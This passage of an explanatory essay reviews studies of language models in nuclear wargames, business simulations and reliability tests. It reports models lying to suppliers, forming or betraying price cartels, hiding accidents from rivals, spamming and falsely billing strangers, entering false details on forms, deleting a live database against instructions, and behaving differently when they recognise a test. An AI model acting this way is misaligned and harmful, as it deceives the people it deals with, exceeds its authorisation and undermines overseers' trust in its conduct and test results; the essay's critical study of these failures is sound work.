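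Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 to avoid harmful answers made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. That is possible, but the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too. In one, the rival was trying to overthrow the government, and the model's instructions included the phrase "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would do that.

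A final turn also removes much of the reason for restraint, because nobody can retaliate once the game is over. A real country would still face its enemy's missiles.

### Strategic skill and good judgement

Claude won all six of its games that had no deadline, which is the clearest sign of strategic skill. Payne also thinks Claude used cunning deception, building up trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced.

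The evidence for deliberate deception is weaker than it looks. According to Payne's most detailed account of the procedure, each side saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, together with the rival's action. A false signal could therefore affect a model's reputation, but it couldn't disguise the move it referred to. Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting a reputation for restraint when it suddenly struck near the end of one game. But on that turn GPT-5.2 chose exactly the level of escalation it had signalled, and an accident raised that level to all-out war.

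The models' forecasts were fairly good by Payne's measure, which counts a forecast as accurate if it falls within 50 points of the rival's action. Claude's were accurate 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But that margin is generous at the lower levels, where a forecast of border incursions (50) would count as accurate whether the rival made a formal protest (3) or attacked targets deep inside the country (90).

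Some forecasts also failed at decisive moments. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

None of these results shows good judgement about nuclear weapons. Victory depended on territory, not the number of deaths, so a model could win by making choices that would be monstrous in reality. The absence of concessions is also weak evidence of bad judgement, because giving ground usually meant losing points.

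The models' handling of accidents is more worrying. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and the affected model never told its rival, although its instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Admitting the accident would not have lost the model any territory, and might have stopped the rival from treating it as a deliberate attack. The rival might not have believed the admission, but saying nothing in a real crisis could be disastrous.

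The models showed some restraint. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games but never chose to attack them, and GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets. Real leaders have shown much more restraint, and have not used nuclear weapons in any crisis since 1945.

### Earlier wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated a world of eight countries, all run by copies of the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. A separate model described the results of these actions. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and told them their actions would have real consequences.

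All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. One of the five, GPT-4-Base, had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so the researchers reported its results separately. The study had no human players, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the game itself.

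*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same situation. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

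Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the results were mixed. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Making every player a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" had no significant effect on the outcome, which is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting how different leaders would behave.

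The models are now old. The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so models that chose differently from the experts were not necessarily wrong.

### Results that depend on the game

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, found much less escalation in the game they describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The two countries avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the analysts told that country to settle a border dispute on its own terms.

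League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed more than one thing from Payne's game. They propose running a single model in a single scenario a few hundred times, varying whether players have fixed goals and whether they choose from a menu. This experiment would be cheap and well worth doing.

But the rules probably aren't the whole explanation. In the same scenario of Payne's game, Claude and Gemini escalated as far as threatening cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never did more than hint that they might use nuclear weapons.

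But GPT-5.2 showed less restraint in another test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a fictional conflict against a country that could not retaliate. The models were told that their leaders expected them to win. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in at least 93% of runs in every version of the test.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result when it asked eight models to recommend actions in scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, each model, including GPT-5.2, recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. A launch rate is therefore almost meaningless without a description of the test.

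The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up using the English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect and launched in most runs in every language.

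Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models' training texts encourage escalation. Writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the public record. Touchent's language effect fits this explanation, but neither work tested it by changing a model's training data.

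The countries involved also affect the answers. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test by Fitoussi (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered a strike that would kill Chinese civilians in 27 of 32 runs, but never ordered one when the civilians were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern.

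### From a simulation to a real crisis

A model may also behave differently when it treats an exercise as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Choosing a strike in a board game doesn't show that a model would choose one in a real crisis, but a model that can't tell the two apart might treat a real crisis as a game. Rivera and colleagues' models still escalated after being told that the consequences were real, but the countries were named after colours, so the models may still have treated the scenario as a simulation.

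A fixed list of answers can hide what a model would otherwise recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers to questions about escalation and 39% of answers to the other questions. The models' 40 alternatives mostly combined actions or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included a nuclear element.

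People escalate in wargames too. League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action more strongly than real life does. Comparing models in a game with real leaders since 1945 would therefore be unfair. Payne adds that the peaceful record since then is short and may be partly due to luck. A fair comparison would be with people playing the same game, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. Even that would show only whether models act like people, not whether they decide well, because nobody knows the right answer in most of these crises.

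For now, wargames are more useful for finding a system's faults than for proving it safe. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, recommends using them to find faults and argues that no wargame involving language models should inform policy without a documented safety case that others can check.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise a leader than to launch a weapon itself. But its advice can still do harm. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials will carry out a system's proposals with little thought, in effect delegating the decision to it.

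A leader in a hurry might also ask for advice only once. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, some answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. Consistent models were not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on these prompts, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

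## Can models set strategy for a business?

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025. SKAI votes on decisions that are much less clearly defined than those in a card game or a wargame. As long as the human directors can outvote it, the fund hasn't delegated those decisions to it.

The rules of poker define the players, the legal actions and what counts as winning. A company has to decide for itself whether it wants profit this year or a larger share of the market in five years. It also has to work out what its options are, and its most dangerous rival may not exist yet. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, add that feedback on strategic decisions is slow and noisy.

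Noise alone can make a simple question hard to answer. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 sandwiches a week, give or take about 10, and wants to know whether a higher price would cut sales by 5%. If it compares n weeks at each price, the random error in the difference is about 14/√n sandwiches a week. Reducing that error to 2.5 sandwiches, half the expected drop, takes 32 weeks at each price, or 64 weeks in total. Over that time, sales may also change because of the seasons or a new competitor.

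### Writing and judging business plans

A strategist who isn't given a list of options has to think of some and then choose. Csaszar and colleagues compared business plans written by language models with those of entrepreneurs from a start-up accelerator, and the models' judgements of plans with those of investors from a start-up competition. The models did about as well as the people on both tasks. However, a plan that reads well can still fail, and the comparison doesn't show whether companies that followed the models' plans would have made money.

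In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared language models' rankings of business models with those of human experts. They used one set of 60 business models written by AI and another 60 from a competition. The language models' individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined evaluations across different models, prompts and assigned roles, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

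Combining scores works because random errors partly cancel out. If a single score out of 10 is typically off by 2 points at random, the average of 16 independent scores is typically off by about 0.5. But if every model gives an extra point to a plan with confident prose, the average still contains that extra point. Agreement with experts is only as useful as the experts' ability to predict which plans will succeed, which the study didn't test.

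In *Need a Business Plan?*, Blumberg quotes Ketkar, who calls the technology "McKinsey-in-a-box" and says that everyone now has access to high-level strategic decision-making. If so, the technology seems less likely to give any one company a lasting advantage. A plan to open the only late-night pharmacy in town is worth much less if three rivals get the same plan from the same model. Felin and Holweg's emphasis on theories that others don't yet believe is most convincing here, because even a correct strategy can be worthless if everyone has it.

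### The virtual car company

Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge tested whether a model could both propose a strategy and carry it out. Between February and July 2024, GPT-4o ran a company in a simulation of the US car market. The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024) reports 344 human participants, who were either university students in Central and South Asia or executives at a South Asian bank.

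Each round represented a financial year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, players tried to increase the company's market value without being fired by a virtual board that set performance targets.

GPT-4o beat the top human players on nearly every measure. It designed appealing cars at low cost, and overtook the best student in market share and profitability three rounds ahead. Yet the board fired it sooner than it fired the students. The researchers, quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?*, attribute this to its difficulty with rare shocks such as the market collapse during the Covid-19 pandemic. The executives were also fired sooner than the students, so the problem wasn't unique to AI.

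A strategy that ignores shocks can look successful for years. For example, a strategy might double profits in normal years but bankrupt the company in any year with a shock. If each year has a 10% chance of a shock, the company has a 73% chance of surviving three years (0.9³), but only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Anyone who judges the strategist on three years of profit will therefore usually conclude that the strategy is excellent.

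The experiment is weak evidence about executives in general. The detailed comparison covered only the best two students and the best two executives, and the executives worked in banking, not car-making. Mudassir also founded the company that designed the game. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that the researchers concluded AI "cannot assume the full responsibility of a CEO" in markets that serve humans. One model's dismissal from one game is far too little evidence for that conclusion, and there is no known repeat with a newer model.

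### Five hundred days in charge

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave newer models a similar job. Each of 16 models ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The models could set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. The simulator hid how satisfied customers were and how much they would pay, so the models had to infer both from sales, cancellations and social media posts. Costs often came weeks before the income they were meant to produce, and competitors kept raising the quality that customers expected.

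| Player | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | bankrupt by day 59 | 3 |

Across all the models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Each of the ten models not in the table finished with less than its starting cash even in its best run.

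The rule-based program kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The researchers tried a range of settings for it in the simulator and reported the best one, while the models had no chance to practise first. Its win is therefore weaker evidence against the models than it seems, but it does show that a simple strategy could have beaten all of them. The researchers loosely estimate the most anyone could earn at $2.2 billion.

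One good result is a poor reason to put a model in charge of a business. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than $10 million in its best run, but its other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190. Every run used the same random seed, a number that fixes much of the simulator's randomness, so the results may not hold for a different market.

The stronger models seem to have understood the market better. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the most effective channels than random choice would, and forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three of the weak models did. Fable also spent 88% of its development budget, compared with Grok 4.20's 11%, on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors were slower to copy. These are correlations across a handful of models, so they don't show which habit led to higher earnings.

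The final balance also doesn't show what condition the company was in. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers partway through its best run. Since only cash on the last day counted, it could make sense to stop investing and collect what remained. Owners who wanted the company to continue after day 500 would want a different strategy, but they couldn't tell from the score which model could provide it.

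### A year with a vending machine

The best models do better at running a smaller business, which has fewer decisions to coordinate. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers online, bargains by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

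GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench ranking in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Andon Labs, which runs the test, has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so even Astra fell far short. The leading models kept using their tools steadily all year and found good prices by bargaining hard or switching suppliers.

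Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on other tests, came twelfth in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Suspicion that it was being tested may have made it timid, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, also did badly, with $5,422, so there may be another explanation.

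Several models made part of their money by deceiving suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00 for a can of soda, a price it had requested but had not got. It was actually paying $1.35. The rival matched the false price. In another run, Opus multiplied its real costs by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up on purpose.

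GPT-6 Astra finished first without ever lying, so deception wasn't necessary for a high score. Deception may also be more profitable in the simulation than in real business. Chen and colleagues object that suppliers played by a language model can reward promises that a real supplier would not believe. A real supplier could also check a quote or refuse to deal with the company again. Models may also behave better when they believe the people are real. In a talk, Andon Labs warned that models behave differently in simulations, and mentioned that Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason not to pay (slides published by AI Engineer, 2026).

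### High prices without a secret agreement

Vending-Bench Arena is the competitive version, in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus.

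Sol's move made sense for a day, but it could easily have backfired. Suppose two machines sell 100 drinks a day between them and customers always choose the cheaper one. If both charge $2.15, each sells 50 drinks at a profit of $0.65, or $32.50 a day. If one drops to $2.14, it takes every sale and earns $64 that day. But if that starts a price war and both charge $1.55 from the next day, each earns only $2.50 a day. After three days, the machine that cut its price first has made $69, compared with $97.50 if both had stayed at $2.15.

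A seller that expects a price cut to start a price war may keep its price high without any agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms' prices, told them to seek long-run profit and never mentioned collusion. The agents could see past prices but could not talk to each other, and they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went, and the agents referred to the danger of a price war in their written reasoning.

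This looks like excellent strategy to the company, but customers pay higher prices, and the company may face penalties if regulators treat those prices as collusion. A manager who sees only the profit can't tell whether the agent found cheaper suppliers or stopped competing.

Explicit price-fixing, at least, seems to depend on the model version. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It averaged $8,094 over its four games, far less than GPT-6 Sol's $10,530, but Sol didn't collude in those games either.

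### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. It found unusual products and suppliers but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, invented a payment account and let employees talk it into discounts. An employee discount made little sense because nearly all of its customers were employees.

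The second phase was mostly profitable. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the changes, which included a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles, arrived together, so nobody can say how much each one helped. Anthropic thought it especially useful to force the agent to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent acting as chief executive was less impressive, since it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused.

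The shop's agents were also still easy to mislead. One was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A game's list of legal moves would have excluded that contract, but the shop's employees could suggest anything to the agents.

Without such controls, agents can do a lot of damage. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven models $300 each and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Most of the other agents chose to stay idle most of the time.

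Andon Labs set stricter rules for a test that began on 30 November 2026. Three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and had 77 hours to make a profit. They could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer easy refunds. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
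|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending very little. It read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including some who wanted a Santa actor who was available in time. Fable found products that people would buy, such as energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day. It also refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, which Neon did twice.

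The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is the best strategist. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640, almost enough to cover the roughly $1,710 it spent, provided the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* also depend heavily on single ventures. The funeral business made two sales and still lost $503, half of Fable's total loss. The benchmark had no human participants, and few human founders would make a profit in three days either.

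Anthropic also ran a trial, Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees and made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, people with a stronger model got better deals than people with a weaker one, but those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. A seller who gets $50 for a bicycle can't tell that a better agent would have got $60. A business that delegates its purchasing to a model could lose money this way for years without any visible mistake.

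### The forecasts behind a strategy

A decision to build a factory depends on forecasts of demand, costs and what rivals will do. ForecastBench tests models on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. It scores forecasts by squared error, as in the negotiation experiment that Jiang and Wang proposed. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

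The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty (lower is better). The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, already better than the general public. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-6 and the current Claude models came out after that comparison, so the best models may well have caught up, but the projection alone can't confirm it.

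Even a model that matched superforecasters would have shown only part of what a strategist needs. ForecastBench supplies the questions, but a company has to work out which questions to ask, such as whether a supplier is about to start selling directly to its customers. Most of the benchmark's questions are also about what will happen, whereas a company setting a price needs to know what would happen if it cut that price, including how rivals would respond.

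A company could test a model's strategic judgement before delegating any decisions to it. For each decision over a year, the model and the managers would each forecast the results of every serious option. The company can check only the forecasts for the option it picks, so it should choose at random when two options look about equally good. That would stop a model from looking accurate just because managers tend to pick safe options. A large company that sets prices in hundreds of shops could collect enough cases in a few months, but a company that makes one acquisition every few years will never have enough to run the test.

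## Why is a high average score not enough for delegation?

If a company tests a model on thousands of pricing decisions and it gets 99% of them right, it is still likely to make a mistake over a long series of decisions. If each decision has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting 100 right in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 decisions.

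The average also hides whether errors occur separately or together. Suppose the only possible error is a bad exchange rate, which has a 1% chance of occurring and makes all 100 prices wrong. Average accuracy is still 99%, and the chance of a run with no errors rises to 99%. But in the other 1% of runs every price is wrong, which could do far more damage than an occasional single mistake.

### Four parts of reliability

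In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which involve dealing with simulated airline customers. Each agent tried each task five times.

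Consistency measures whether an agent's repeated attempts at a task end the same way. An agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. All the models had low scores, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

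Inconsistency makes it easy to oversell an agent. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A demonstration that shows the best of five attempts is therefore a poor guide to how reliably the agent will work for customers.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions, renamed data fields and made some of the agents' tools fail. Most models coped well with broken tools, but their ability to handle rewording varied widely. This matters for any agent that deals with the public, because one customer will ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan".

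The third part, predictability, includes calibration, which is whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated agent is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Recent models, particularly Claude models, have become noticeably better calibrated.

An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases a doctor should review. For that, the agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to make this distinction had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

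The last consideration is how severe the errors are. A language model checked the airline conversations for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, and weighted each breach 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for severity. The best recent models broke fewer rules, and most breaches were mild. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches.

That scale probably understates the worst errors, since its top weight is only four times its lowest. The paper mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, which is surely more than four times as bad as a slightly wrong refund. Competence also does not ensure that a system stays within its authorised tasks. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception in those tests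 and had trouble keeping to what it was authorised to do.

Rabanser and colleagues combined the three parts other than severity into an overall score. Over about two years, that score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, although accuracy improved a good deal. This is decent evidence about the reliability of mid-2026 models, but weak evidence about GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, which the study didn't include. The study also used only 26 airline tasks, which is very few. The overall score also penalises agents that reach the right result by a different route each time, which an auditor may mind but many users won't.

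An agent with high enough average accuracy must also be fairly consistent. If it succeeds on 99% of its attempts on average, it must score at least 0.96 for consistency, because (2 × 0.99 − 1)² ≈ 0.96. But higher accuracy does not limit how bad the remaining errors can be.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A system that abstains when it doesn't know the answer is easier to delegate to, because a person can take over those cases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses factual questions to measure whether systems do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm revised the question set in October 2026.

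GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

These figures are the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which include those it answered partially or declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Astra's accuracy is lower, so it did not correctly answer at least 21 of every 100 questions, and it gave a wrong answer to at least 12 of those (0.59 × 21).

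A model that answers more questions correctly can still be the worse choice. Suppose model A answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 25, it answers 15 (60%) wrongly and declines 10. Model B answers only 60 correctly, but of the other 40 it answers two (5%) wrongly and declines 38. A's answers are right 83% of the time (75 out of 90), compared with 97% for B's (60 out of 62). A hospital that can pass the declined questions to a doctor would probably prefer B.

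However, a low rate means little by itself. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%.

Most tests are graded in a way that encourages guessing. If a wrong answer is penalised no more than a blank, a guess can only help, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced the test. Yet its own main ranking does little to discourage guessing. Under the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October, avoiding wrong answers counts for 5% of the total, so the gap between 59% and 4% is worth less than three points out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall.

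Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours of publication. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Neither figure can be compared with the 59%, which is a newer model's rate on Artificial Analysis' own test. Anyone choosing between systems needs to know what each rate is a share of.

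### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Two prescribing systems could both be 99% accurate, each making 100 errors in 10,000 requests. System A mostly errs by refusing people who should get the drug, while System B more often errs by approving people who shouldn't.

For an addictive painkiller, say that a wrong approval does $5,000 worth of harm and a wrong refusal costs $100 for another visit. For insulin, a wrong refusal could put a patient in hospital within days, so say that it costs $5,000 and a wrong approval $500. If each system makes the same mix of errors with both drugs, the total costs are:

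| | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Cost with painkillers | Cost with insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 90 | $59,000 | $455,000 |
| System B | 60 | 40 | $304,000 | $230,000 |

A is much better for painkillers and B for insulin, although they are equally accurate. Even if B improved to 99.5% by halving both kinds of error, its painkiller errors would still cost $152,000, more than twice as much as A's, so A would be the better choice for painkillers despite being less accurate.

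Rare, enormous costs are the hardest to estimate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose one decision in 20,000 causes $10 million of damage. These failures add $500 to the average cost of a decision, but a test of 1,000 decisions has a 95% chance of including none of them.

### How many trials show that failures are rare

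If a system fails each case independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians use this value of p as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures occur in n trials.

300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

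The trials also have to be independent. Running the same 26 tasks a thousand times gives 26,000 results, but these provide almost no evidence about performance on a 27th task. Thousands of questions written from one template have the same problem.

How much testing a system needs depends on the alternative to using it. If doctors make a certain mistake once in 100 cases, about 300 trials without that mistake are enough to show that the system does better, and it would be unreasonable to demand 30,000 before letting it help. The larger number is appropriate when a single error could be catastrophic, or when the system will make so many decisions that even a tiny error rate would harm many people.

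Some safety standards are too strict to verify by testing alone. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by trial would take 3 billion hours without such an error. Aircraft engineers instead work out how each part can fail and add backups. Nobody can yet break a language model down into parts with known failure rates, although a developer can add ordinary software to check its output, for example to enforce a maximum dose.

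A new version of a model also needs new trials. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than GPT-6.1 Sol but 14 points lower on a test about software, because it more often left out key facts. A company that had approved the older model to answer questions about software could have got worse answers after upgrading.

### Cases that tests leave out

Even a large test may contain few of the cases that matter most. A condition that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 500 patients. If it does appear, it will usually be in a single case, and a system could get that case wrong and still score 99.8%.

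Test designers also need answers they can grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks therefore favour precisely specified tasks, which can make systems look better or worse than they are. Cases where experts disagree on the diagnosis are hard to grade, but they are the ones where a hospital would most want to know what the system does.

Hostile cases are even harder to sample, because how common they are depends on what attackers have discovered. A trick that was absent from last year's requests may make up a tenth of next month's if someone discovers it. The superhuman Go program that lost to amateurs had an excellent record before someone searched for its weakness. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so their scores measure how agents perform when nobody is trying to fool them.

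For known rare cases, a hospital can collect, say, 300 records of patients with kidney failure and report the system's score on them separately. That doesn't help with conditions nobody thought to include.

### One model, the same mistake everywhere

Doctors have had different teachers and patients, so one will often catch what another misses. Copies of a model have the same internal numbers and the same gaps in their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

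This makes a second opinion from the same model much less useful. If two doctors each miss a dangerous combination 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it in only 0.25% of cases. Two copies of a model with the same 5% error rate may both miss it in nearly 5% of cases. In CausalDS, about half of the badly wrong numerical answers recurred in all three runs. A different company's model would be a better check, though models trained on much of the same text may miss some of the same things, as doctors do when they follow the same mistaken guideline.

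A widely used system can do a lot of harm before anyone notices. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from Epic, a hospital records software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It was a predictive model, not a language model, but a language model can also seem accurate in its developer's tests and then do much worse in use.

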